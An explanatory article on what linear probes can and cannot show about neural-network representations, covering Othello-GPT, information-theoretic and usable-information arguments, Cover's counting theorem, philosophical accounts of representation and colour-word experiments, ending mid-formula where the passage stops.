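# Linear probes for colour, direction and board state in neural networks: what they can and cannot establish about learned representations

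## What a linear probe is and what it is asked to show

A linear probe is a classifier or regression that researchers fit to the internal numbers of a neural network to predict some property of the network's input. Fitting the probe doesn't change the network, and in the cases that matter most, the network was never given the property as a label. A probe might use the numbers that a language model computes for the word "turquoise" to estimate where turquoise lies on a chart of perceived colour. Another could use the numbers that a game-playing network computes after twenty moves to predict the disc on each square of the board. If the predictions are good, the network's internal state carries information about colour or the board. Most of the argument over probes is about whether the network uses that information, which good predictions alone don't establish.

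*Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), traces the method to work from 2015 by Arne Köhn and by Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. The layer-by-layer version comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), in which Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to each of many layers in image-recognition networks. They compared the classifiers to thermometers measuring temperature at many places at once.

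### Tokens, layers and activations

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and single moves in a game model. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc.

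The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (512 in Othello-GPT), and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers (eight in Othello-GPT). In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the sequence, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. A sequence of twenty moves therefore produces an 8-by-20 grid of activations in Othello-GPT, and a probe usually takes one of them as input.

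Layers in a transformer do not overwrite each other's work. Each adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write one layer as two additions, first of the outputs of all the attention heads and then of the output of the MLP:

x_mid = x + Σ Att(x)
x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

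After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score per token, and these scores become probabilities for the next token. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, something an early layer adds can stay there to the end, and a probe would find it even if no later layer uses it.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

For a property with a fixed set of classes, the probe is

p = softmax(Wx)

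where x is the activation and W is a matrix with one row of weights for each class. Each row yields a weighted sum of the numbers in x. The softmax function exponentiates these sums and divides each by their total, so that the results are probabilities. (Alain and Bengio also add a constant b for each class.) On an Othello board the classes for a square might be black, white and empty, which makes 3 × 512 = 1,536 weights per square and 98,304 for all 64 squares.

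When the property is a set of coordinates, the probe has no softmax and is an ordinary linear regression, ŷ = Wx + b. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) fitted such a regression from language-model vectors for colour words to CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance corresponds to perceived difference. Its axes are lightness, red to green and blue to yellow.

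To train the probe, researchers freeze the network's weights, run the network on many inputs, and store the activations from one layer. They give each stored activation its correct label, which they know from another source, such as a program that plays out the game. They then adjust only W until the probe's probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. For a softmax classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, this fitting problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so no local minimum is worse than the global one. A low score from a properly fitted linear probe therefore means that no other choice of W would do much better on the training data.

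A high score needs more care to interpret, because a linear model with enough weights and few enough examples can fit labels that have nothing to do with the activations. The colour regression had 330 colour samples, each with a vector of about a thousand numbers. Abdou and colleagues therefore penalised large weights and used cross-validation, fitting on five-sixths of the samples and scoring on the remaining sixth, in rotation. Only scores on held-out data are worth quoting, and how the data are held out also matters. Li and colleagues split pairs of activation and square state at random, four-fifths for training and one-fifth for validation, which can put positions from the same game in both sets. Nanda and colleagues instead tested their probes on 1,000 separate games.

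A probe's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Belinkov gives the example of a hypothetical result of 87.8, which could be high or low depending on the comparison. The usual minimum is the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In Othello, where each square has one of three states, always answering "empty" is right 52.95% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Guessing the most likely state of each square at each point in a game reaches 61.8% in the experiments of Nanda and colleagues. Neither method uses the network's activations. Stricter comparisons, including networks with random weights and control tasks with arbitrary labels, change the interpretation of several well-known results.

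### Why the probe is linear

Alain and Bengio's original results show that a linear probe measures how well a weighted sum can extract information from a layer, rather than just whether the information is present. No layer can add information about the input that the layer below did not have. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier with a thousand categories, the error of their probes fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block. The pixels already contained all the information, but in a form that no weighted sum could use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file in hexadecimal code. Both contain the same information, but a person can quickly recognise the lion only from the photograph. It is not very surprising that the later layers made the categories easy to read, because the network had learned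 to output those same categories. The studies of colour, direction and board state fit the same kind of probe to other labels, a possibility that Alain and Bengio mention only in passing.

Restricting the probe to weighted sums leaves the hard part of the computation to the network. A nonlinear probe with its own hidden layer might work out the board from a record of the moves, so its success wouldn't show that the network had computed the board. A second reason for the restriction is that the components of a transformer begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so a property that a linear probe can read is in a form that the next layer could also use.

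This practice is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses, while the weak form covers only some.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is hard to refute, because any counterexample can count as a feature it never covered. They propose replacing both with claims about one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. A successful probe supports a claim of this kind, but it does not quite establish that the feature has a consistent direction, meaning that moving along the same vector always turns one value of the concept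 into another. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), a study of image models, distinguishes this property from classes being separable by a linear classifier. It treats separability as well supported in many modern models, but does not take it to imply a consistent direction.

### Surface statistics or the process behind them

Researchers have used probes in a dispute about what a network can learn from prediction. A network trained only to continue text or lists of moves might rely on what Li and colleagues call "surface statistics", a long list of correlations among tokens that does not reflect the process that produced them. Or it might build some internal representation of that process, such as the position on the board or the layout of the room in the story. The difference matters in practice because correlations may fail on inputs unlike the training data, where a representation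 of the process could still work.

The dispute has developed since 2022 but remains unresolved. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues against the inference that language models capture only string statistics because they learn from strings, which it calls the "String Statistics Strawman". It says that modern models generalise in ways that older models based on counts of short word sequences could not. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) supports a similar conclusion with tasks in invented languages, and reports checks that the intended answers do not follow from word-sequence counts in large text collections. This is good evidence against the crudest version of the surface view, but it concerns behaviour and leaves open how the network produces it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of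 a program that predicts every position in noughts and crosses from a stored table of move sequences. Few people would say that this program had a model of the game, and the paper concludes that answering the question requires examining the network's internals.

When Li and colleagues introduced Othello-GPT, they cited three earlier findings, on colour, direction and true-or-false facts about a described world, as hints that language models go beyond surface statistics. Only part of this evidence comes from linear probes on networks trained only on prediction, though later writers often treat the three findings as one kind of result. For colour, Abdou and colleagues compared the similarities among colour words inside a model with the distances between colours in CIELAB, and added the linear regression as a second test. For direction, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick put examples in the model's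 prompt and judged the text it produced, which tests behaviour and involves no probe. For true-or-false facts, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas first trained two language models further on synthetic tasks, then looked for the state of the described world in their activations.

Othello is a cleaner case because the process that generates the data is fully known. Two players, Black and White, take turns on an 8 by 8 board that starts with two discs of each colour in the centre, and Black moves first. According to World Othello's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player must place each disc so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal row of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own. All the discs in between flip to the player's colour. A player must pass if no such move exists and may not pass otherwise. In the sample game that accompanies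 the rules, Black opens on C4 and White answers on C3. The disc on D4 starts white, turns black after the first move and turns white again after the second, although neither move was played on D4. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but one has to track the flips to work out their colours.

### Decodable, used, and a model of the world

Suppose a linear probe correctly predicts the colour of D4 in nearly every held-out game. Three claims might follow, and each needs different evidence.

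The smallest claim is that the colour is decodable, meaning that some weights W and bias b keep the average error below a stated tolerance at this layer and over this distribution of games. The probe's score is direct evidence for this. However, a probe labelled "colour" may be responding to something that only correlates with colour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internals of networks, gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. A failed probe does not show that the property is absent, since the network may represent it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

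Saying that the network uses the colour of D4 means that changing the decoded information would change the output to match, so that moves which depend on D4 become legal or illegal in the network's predictions. Fitting a probe doesn't test this, because it doesn't involve the network's output. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare the situation to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent it.

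A probe can read information that the network does not appear to use. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, could read the board from a one-layer Othello network, but editing it did not change the network's predictions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. A probe reads the count well from some last-layer activations that no longer affect the answer, but finds little in some middle-layer activations that flip the answer. A probe's weights also do not establish which parts of an activation matter. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google. They compared the features that the probe weighted most with those that drove the model's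 output, and the two lists overlapped by about 12%. Removing features on both lists flipped up to 27% of outputs, against 6% for features on the probe's list alone and 1% for random ones. Evidence that a network uses information therefore has to come from interventions, which are deliberate changes to activations while the network runs.

The largest claim is that the network has a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give this a definition that builds on the probe:

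φ(w) = g(f(α(w)))

Here w is the state of the world, α is the process of observation that turns it into input, f is the network up to the probed layer, and g is a simple function such as a linear probe. The equation requires that what g reads from the activations equal φ(w), a simplified description of the world. For Othello, w is a game in progress, α records its moves, and φ gives the position on the board. Since g is only a probe, the definition would be too easy to satisfy without further conditions. A world model therefore counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it directly from the input, and as "emergent" only if none can read it from the output. The condition on the input matters because counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear map of geography, so a probe that finds geography in a language model may be finding what was already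 in the text statistics.

A network can also use a feature without having a general world model. Alec Radford and colleagues found in 2017 that one neuron in a network trained on Amazon reviews tracked the reviewer's sentiment, and that fixing its value made the generated text positive or negative. The network used sentiment, but sentiment is only one aspect of a review and seldom determines the next character. A general world model would have to represent much more of the state and work across a wide range of inputs, and one successful probe on one kind of text is little evidence of either. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose language models is a "local" world model, which works for some kinds of input and is irrelevant to the rest.

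## What linear decodability implies in theory

Mathematically, no layer can add information about the input, so a good probe score can show at most that the network put existing information into a more convenient form. Even that claim requires a definition of "convenient" and a comparison with the input.

### Activations contain no more than the input

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a target T, such as the colour of the Othello square D4, and an activation R, it is

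I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T), the entropy of T, is the average uncertainty about T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R. If D4 is black after twenty moves in half of a set of games and white in the other half, its entropy is one bit. The list of moves removes all the uncertainty, so it carries the whole bit. By the data-processing inequality, no function of a variable carries more information about a target than the variable itself does. Activations are a function of the input, so they carry at most one bit about D4 too.

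*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses this inequality to critique probing. It treats a probe as an estimator of mutual information. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss is never lower than H(T | R), so subtracting the loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about T. If a probe predicts the colour of D4 with a loss of 0.1 bits, the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about it. Better probes give tighter bounds, so the paper recommends the most accurate probe available, however complex, despite the usual preference for simple ones.

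They then argue that the answer is known in advance. Assume that the language model BERT never produces the same vector for two different words in context. One could then, in principle, recover a sentence S from its vectors, and the inequality applies in both directions:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

If BERT gives every sentence a different vector, the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. A perfect probe would therefore measure how much information sentences contain about grammar, which is a fact about language rather than about BERT. The assumption is mild, because two long vectors of real numbers are almost never identical. It is just as plausible for many untrained networks, which would then contain as much of this information as trained ones.

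Pimentel and colleagues predicted parts of speech in eleven languages from BERT's vectors and from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. In English the labels have an entropy of 3.61 bits. About 0.23 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, a difference of only 4.4% of the entropy. In six of the eleven languages BERT did no better than fastText or slightly worse. In theory BERT should never do worse, since a BERT vector determines the word and so contains all the information in the word's fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the difficulty of learning the right function from a finite training set, even though they had picked the best of 50 trained probes for each estimate. The results of real probes therefore depend partly on how easily the information can be extracted. They call for a rigorous account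 of "ease of extraction" but do not offer one.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a candidate. Their motivating case is an intercepted message in code. By Shannon's measure the encrypted text carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computation would decrypt it. For any realistic reader it carries almost none. They therefore define information relative to a set V of predictors that the reader can use:

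H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any f in V can reach
I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct answer y when given x, and ∅ stands for no input. Usable information is how much x can improve prediction by predictors in V. If V contains every possible function, the definition reduces to mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed noise level, it reduces to R², the share of variance explained, multiplied by the total variance of the target. The R² of a regression from word vectors to colour coordinates therefore measures usable information on a different scale.

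Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. Decrypting a message, for example, increases the information an ordinary reader can use. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this is consistent with the data-processing inequality because processing only makes existing information more usable. Usable information increases in this way in ResNet-50, where probe error falls with depth.

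This reply makes linear probing defensible, but it changes what a probe's score shows. A good score on the activations is evidence about the network's processing only if it beats the score of the same kind of probe on the input. *Conditional probing* (2021) and *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) build such comparisons into the score. The result also depends on V, the set of allowed predictors, which the researcher chooses. Linear predictors are a reasonable choice if the question is what the next layer can pick up with a weighted sum. If the question is whether the information is there at all, Pimentel and colleagues are right to advise using the strongest probe instead.

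Usable information is also practical to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from a finite sample comes close to the true value if V is simple enough relative to the number of examples. For linear regression with bounded weights, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. With few examples and many weights, the bound is too loose to be much use.

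### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

Suppose someone attaches one of two labels to each of p points in an N-dimensional space. For how many of the 2^p possible labellings can a flat boundary through the origin separate the two classes? The answer goes by the name of Cover's theorem, after the information theorist Thomas Cover, although Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credits several earlier proofs. The count is

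C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

provided that the points are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Take a separable labelling of the first p points. If some separating boundary passes through the new point, a slight shift puts the point on either side, and the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing a boundary through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so C(p, N−1) of the old labellings yield two. Hence

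C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1)

A single point has two labellings, and repeated substitution gives the sum.

For example, a line in the plane that need not pass through the origin has the equation w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0. The offset b acts like a weight on a third coordinate that always equals 1, so N is 3. Four points in the plane are in general position if no three of them lie on one line. For such points, the formula gives C(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, so a line can separate 14 of the 16 possible labellings.

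The corners of a square, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), can be given binary labels in 16 ways. Two labellings give every corner the same label, eight single out one corner, and four split the square into two opposite sides. The remaining two group diagonally opposite corners. These are exclusive-or, in which the label depends on whether the two coordinates differ, and the same pattern with the labels swapped. No line can separate the two diagonal pairs. If the line w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0 had (1,0) and (0,1) on its positive side, then w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. If it also had (0,0) and (1,1) on its negative side, then b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, a contradiction. A line can separate the logical "and" of the two coordinates, which only singles out the corner (1,1).

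In high dimensions, the restriction disappears for small samples. When p is no larger than N, the sum in the formula includes every term and C(p, N) equals 2^p, so a linear boundary can produce every labelling. Forty examples have about 1.1 trillion possible labellings, and a probe on 1,000-dimensional activations can fit any of them. Fitting forty labels exactly means solving forty equations in 1,000 unknown weights, and a solution always exists if the forty activations are linearly independent. The same holds for a regression on coordinates, so a probe could fit the colour coordinates of forty colour words perfectly even if they were shuffled among the words. This matters because languages have few common colour terms.

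Cover also calculated that, as random examples with random labels are added one by one, a linear classifier can on average fit about two per weight. A yes-or-no probe on Othello-GPT's 512-dimensional activations has 513 weights, including the offset, so it can separate half of all labellings of 1,026 examples, but fewer than one in a million labellings of 1,200. A perfect fit to many thousands of positions would therefore be strong evidence against pure memorisation. However, the theorem covers only perfect fits, and a probe can do somewhat better than chance on random labels even with far more than 1,026 examples. The theorem also assumes that the activations are in general position, which is not always true of real ones. Othello games that begin with the same moves produce identical activations for those moves.

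Fitting the training data also does not settle how to classify new points. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if two linear boundaries fit the training labels equally well but classify that point differently. If every separable labelling is equally likely, his counts imply that in high dimensions almost every new point is ambiguous until the training set exceeds two examples per weight. With four examples per weight, about a third of new points are still ambiguous. Cover's analysis does not account for examples clustering by category, which a probe needs in order to generalise from fewer examples. Accuracy on held-out data tests for this clustering, because labels unrelated to the activations give chance accuracy there, however well the probe fits the training data. The held-out set also needs to be large enough to make high scores by luck unlikely. Random guessing gets at least 15 of 20 yes-or-no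 answers right about 2% of the time, and a researcher who tries every layer of a network and reports the best result has many chances to get such a score.

Nonlinear probes can fit far more arbitrary labels than linear ones. Kowalczyk's *Counting function theorem for multi-layer networks* extends the count to networks with hidden layers of threshold units. These networks can reach a capacity of two examples per weight, or twice the input dimension for each hidden unit. On 512-dimensional activations, a probe with 512 hidden units could in the best case fit about 524,000 arbitrary labels.

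### What a failed probe leaves open

The exclusive-or pattern shows how a linear probe can miss information that is present. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, a and b, each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. Together they determine whether a and b differ, so the activation carries one bit of information about it. Yet the linear softmax probe with the lowest loss gives each answer a probability of one half in every case, so the linear usable information is zero. A linear boundary can still classify three of the four combinations correctly, so accuracy would make the probe look better than its loss does. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states the general point that a highly nonlinear code can have high total information but low usable information.

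If the activation also includes the product ab, a linear probe can decode whether a and b differ, since a + b − 2ab equals 1 exactly when they do. A transformer's MLP can compute such a combination, so a linear probe might fail at one layer and succeed at the next. Failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence even that the network cannot use the information. The example also weakens success as evidence of learning. Cover extended the counting theorem to fixed nonlinear functions of the input, such as products, which make more labellings linearly separable without any learning. An untrained layer with enough nonlinear units can have a similar effect, which is one reason to probe networks with random weights.

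The probe for "a and b differ" found nothing, but probes for a and for b would have succeeded perfectly. One can say either that the network encodes the difference nonlinearly or that the researcher chose the wrong variable, depending on which variables one takes as basic. Labels for Othello squares later turned out to involve this pattern. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that learned representations are often misaligned with the natural variables of their domain. If so, one can conclude little from a negative result on one set of labels until someone has tried reasonable alternatives. Nobody can try them all, so the safest conclusion from a failed probe is that this property, under this labelling, was not linearly readable at that layer and position.

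### When a decodable state counts as a representation

Engineers often call any internal activation of a network a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science require more, because they use representations to explain behaviour. Nicholas Shea describes them as internal entities that have exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and that interact in internal processes to perform some task. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) draws on this tradition to set three conditions for representation, with a test for each. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the network uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for a particular input.

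Harding defines the information condition so that a probe can test it. Activations carry information about a property if and only if one can find a probe whose held-out loss falls below a threshold. This condition is easy to meet. Given the data-processing argument, even the raw input usually meets it if the probe is powerful enough.

Showing that a network uses a decodable property requires an intervention. Harding's test is to reduce the information about that property in an activation, leave the activation otherwise unchanged, and check whether the network does worse at its task. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode the property, so Harding requires the edit to make every successful probe less certain, provided that the probe is a plausible stand-in for those layers. The same activation also carries other properties, which the edit might damage. In the sentence "The man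 with the children [blank] at us", for example, a model should prefer "waves" to "wave". An edit meant to erase whether the nouns are singular or plural might also disrupt the model's analysis of the sentence structure, and a wrong verb would then not show that the model uses number. Probes for the other properties should therefore give nearly the same predictions before and after the edit. The interventionist account of causation has the same requirement. As Millière and Buckner explain, it holds that X directly causes Y if changing X would change Y with everything else held fixed. No experiment can check every other property, and Harding accepts that real tests will only approximate the ideal.

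Showing that a representation can be wrong also requires an intervention. Suppose a model rejects the correct sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", and someone suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. A probe that outputs "verb" is consistent with this suggestion, but the probe itself may be wrong. Harding would push the activation towards "noun", leaving the rest unchanged, and check whether the model's judgement improves.

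*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that older theories based on information have difficulty explaining how a representation can be wrong. In the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so, which means a representation defined this way could never be false. Mutual information avoids this difficulty because it is an average over many inputs. Activations can carry a great deal of it about a feature and still misrepresent that feature on a particular input.

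Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the error condition. He considers four conditions jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Against Harding, he describes a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with this map as with a perfect one, so misrepresentation alone does not explain failure. But the map can still be wrong, and a driver who left the highways would soon discover its errors. The example therefore counts more against using error alone as an explanation than against requiring that error be possible.

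Yetman's other objection, which matters more in practice, is that Harding's conditions apply to one task at a time, whereas a map of Toronto should help explain journeys between any two points in the city. On Yetman's account, a state counts as a representation only if it supports suitable behaviour across a range of tasks and small changes in conditions, so affecting the output on one kind of prompt is not enough. Harding's single-task standard is easier to meet and better suited to most published experiments, which cover one model and one dataset.

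On both accounts, a network can carry information without representing it. Yetman notes that a map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. The map does not represent the ink, because nothing the traveller does with the map depends on that information. A probe could likewise decode information that a network carries but does not use.

Some philosophers also require a link to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, hold that a state is about something outside the system only if it stands in the right causal and historical relations to that thing. They argue that some language models meet this requirement, particularly those tuned with human feedback. A probe cannot show whether a network meets it, because the probe takes only present activations as input and would give the same score for two identical networks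 with different histories.

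## Colour words compared with perceived colour

If a model is trained only on text, any match between its vectors for colour words and the way people see colours must come from language. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found a modest match, and simple counts of neighbouring words reproduce much of it.

### Colour samples, names and distances

The data on names come from the Color Lexicon of American English, for which 51 speakers each named 330 colour samples (Munsell chips), using one word per chip. The speakers chose their own words and used 122 terms in all. Abdou and colleagues kept the 18 most common, which include "red", "blue", "turquoise" and "maroon", and dropped rare terms such as "puke" and "dew".

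Each chip has a position in CIELAB, a colour space that the International Commission on Illumination designed in 1976. A fixed increase in light is easier to see in a dim sample than in a bright one, so equal steps in physical measurements of light do not look equal. CIELAB compensates by taking roughly the cube root of the measurements, and uses differences between these cube roots for the red–green and blue–yellow axes. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) gives about 2.3 units as the smallest difference that people notice under controlled conditions. Equal distances in CIELAB still do not look exactly equal, so researchers usually correct the straight-line distance with a more elaborate formula, as Abdou and colleagues did.

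The word vectors come from the large versions of three language models: BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in masked words, and ELECTRA, which learns by spotting words that another model has replaced. Abdou and colleagues fed each colour term to the models by itself, in random sentences from the web, and in template sentences such as "the skirt is red" and "i have a red skirt". They averaged the activations into one vector per term at each layer. The templates are the same for every term, so differences between the vectors cannot come from the surrounding sentences.

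### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares the pattern of similarities within one space with the pattern within another, without fitting a map between the spaces.

Suppose that red, orange and blue are equally light and lie at (60, 40), (42, 64) and (0, −40) on the red–green and blue–yellow axes. The straight-line distances are 30 between red and orange, 100 between red and blue, and about 112 between orange and blue. Suppose also that a model's vectors for the three words correlate at 0.8 for red and orange, 0.6 for red and blue, and 0.7 for orange and blue. Red and orange are the closest pair in both spaces, but the second-closest pair is red and blue in the colour space and orange and blue in the model's.

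Kendall's τ measures how well the two orders agree. It is the number of comparisons between two pairs of colours that come out the same way in both spaces, minus the number that come out differently, divided by the total. Here two of the three comparisons agree, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. τ is 1 for identical orders and averages about 0 for unrelated ones. Three colours are far too few for a meaningful test, since unrelated vectors would match the order perfectly one time in six.

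The 18 terms form 153 pairs. Abdou and colleagues placed each term at the average CIELAB position of the chips that speakers gave that name. They converted each distance d between terms to a similarity, exp(−0.001d²), on the theory that beyond a certain distance colours simply look different. The conversion does not affect the score, because τ depends only on the order of the similarities.

### The linear map

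The linear map is a regression from word vectors to CIELAB coordinates. To continue the example, suppose the vectors for "red" and "orange" are (2, 1) and (3, 1), and the map predicts only the blue–yellow coordinate, which is 40 for red and 64 for orange. The weights must satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 40 and 3w₁ + w₂ = 64, so w₁ = 24 and w₂ = −8. Two weights can fit any two words whose vectors are not multiples of each other, so the map has to be tested on a third word. If the vector for "blue" is (−1, 2), the map predicts −24 − 16 = −40, which is the correct coordinate. If the vector is (1, 1), the map wrongly predicts 16, a slightly yellow colour.

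In the real experiment, the examples are chips rather than words. Each chip is represented by the average of the vectors for its names, weighted by how many speakers chose each name. The regression predicts all three CIELAB coordinates, with a penalty on the absolute size of the regression weights. The reported score, selectivity, is the share of variance explained on held-out chips minus the share explained after randomly swapping the chips' coordinates. The swapped version is a control task, a method discussed later.

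The scores for the template sentences, at the best layer of each model, and for vectors from simpler methods were as follows.

| Source of word vectors | RSA (τ) | Linear map (selectivity) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Co-occurrence, 3-word window | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Co-occurrence, 1-word window | 0.14 | 0.72 |

The co-occurrence vectors, which involve no neural network, record the pointwise mutual information between a colour term and every other word, which measures how much more often the two appear near each other than chance would predict.

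A τ of 0.24 means that about 62% of comparisons agree, compared with 50% by chance. The match is weak but probably not an accident, because no model had a significant correlation when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the CIELAB positions among the terms. Choosing the best layer raises the language models' scores somewhat. BERT's average over layers is 0.19, below fastText's 0.23. The highest RSA score, 0.33, came from RoBERTa with colour terms in isolation, but the average over layers in that setting was close to zero.

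### Why the linear map is the weaker test

The linear map's scores look much stronger, but most of that strength could come from the speakers' names for the chips. The vectors for all 330 chips are mixtures of the same 18 word vectors. Because there are so few words and each vector has about a thousand numbers, a linear map can send each word to any colour.

Suppose half the speakers call a chip red and half call it orange. In the example, its vector is (2.5, 1), and the fitted weights predict 52, halfway between red and orange. If "red" and "orange" had arbitrary vectors instead, refitting the weights would again give 40 for red, 64 for orange and 52 for the chip. The prediction for the chip is good because the speakers' votes indicate its position between red and orange, and the word vectors only have to differ from each other.

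Holding out chips does not remove this problem, since the same names occur among the training chips. Swapping the coordinates among chips does not remove it either, because this breaks the link between votes and colours, which arbitrary vectors would also exploit. The problem would explain why the scores vary so little, from 0.70 for one co-occurrence baseline to 0.78 for ELECTRA, and why even a tiny version of BERT reaches 0.73. The penalty on large weights may favour vectors with a suitable geometry, so the large models' small advantage could still be meaningful. A better test would hold out whole colour terms or shuffle the word vectors among the terms. RSA passed a control of that kind, so it is the better evidence here despite its lower scores.

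### Warm colours and the influence of usage

Representations of warm colours such as red, orange and yellow matched CIELAB better than those of cool colours such as blue and green, across models and kinds of context. Abdou and colleagues connect this to a 2017 finding by Edward Gibson and colleagues that speakers of many languages communicate warm colours more efficiently than cool ones. Gibson and colleagues' explanation is that the objects people care about tend to be warm-coloured, while backgrounds tend to be cool.

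To test the connection, Abdou and colleagues computed the surprisal of each chip c:

S(c) = Σ P(w|c) × log(1/P(c|w))

The sum runs over the words w that speakers use for the chip. P(w|c) is the probability that a speaker calls it w, and P(c|w) is the probability that a listener who hears w would pick that chip. Surprisal is high when a chip's names also fit many others. The linear map did worse on such chips, though the correlation was only 0.12 to 0.17. This pattern would also be expected if the map relies on the votes. "Green" covers a large part of the chart, so hearing that a chip is green does not locate it precisely, whichever model supplies the vector. But warm colours also have an advantage in the RSA scores of individual terms, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

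Abdou and colleagues then asked which features of a term's use in web text predict its RSA score. Terms that often occur in fixed phrases matched CIELAB less well, after allowing for word frequency. In "Red Army" or "Black Death", the colour word does not describe how anything looks. Terms that modify a wide variety of words, or that often directly modify a noun, matched better. How often a term appeared in sentences of the form "the banana is yellow" made no significant difference, although such sentences seem the most direct way for text to teach colour. These correlations are only suggestive because they come from 18 terms, but they fit the view that the match depends on how people write about colours.

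### Perceptual structure from word counts

The baselines already show that text statistics carry some information about perceived colour, which is not too surprising because people write about colours they see. Abdou and colleagues also cite studies in which people blind from birth understood well which colours are similar.

A mathematical account of how counts can produce such geometry appeared in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), which applies it to simple word-embedding models as well as larger ones. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend it. The starting point is a table with one entry for each pair of words:

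M(x, y) = (P_xy − P_x P_y) / ½(P_xy + P_x P_y)

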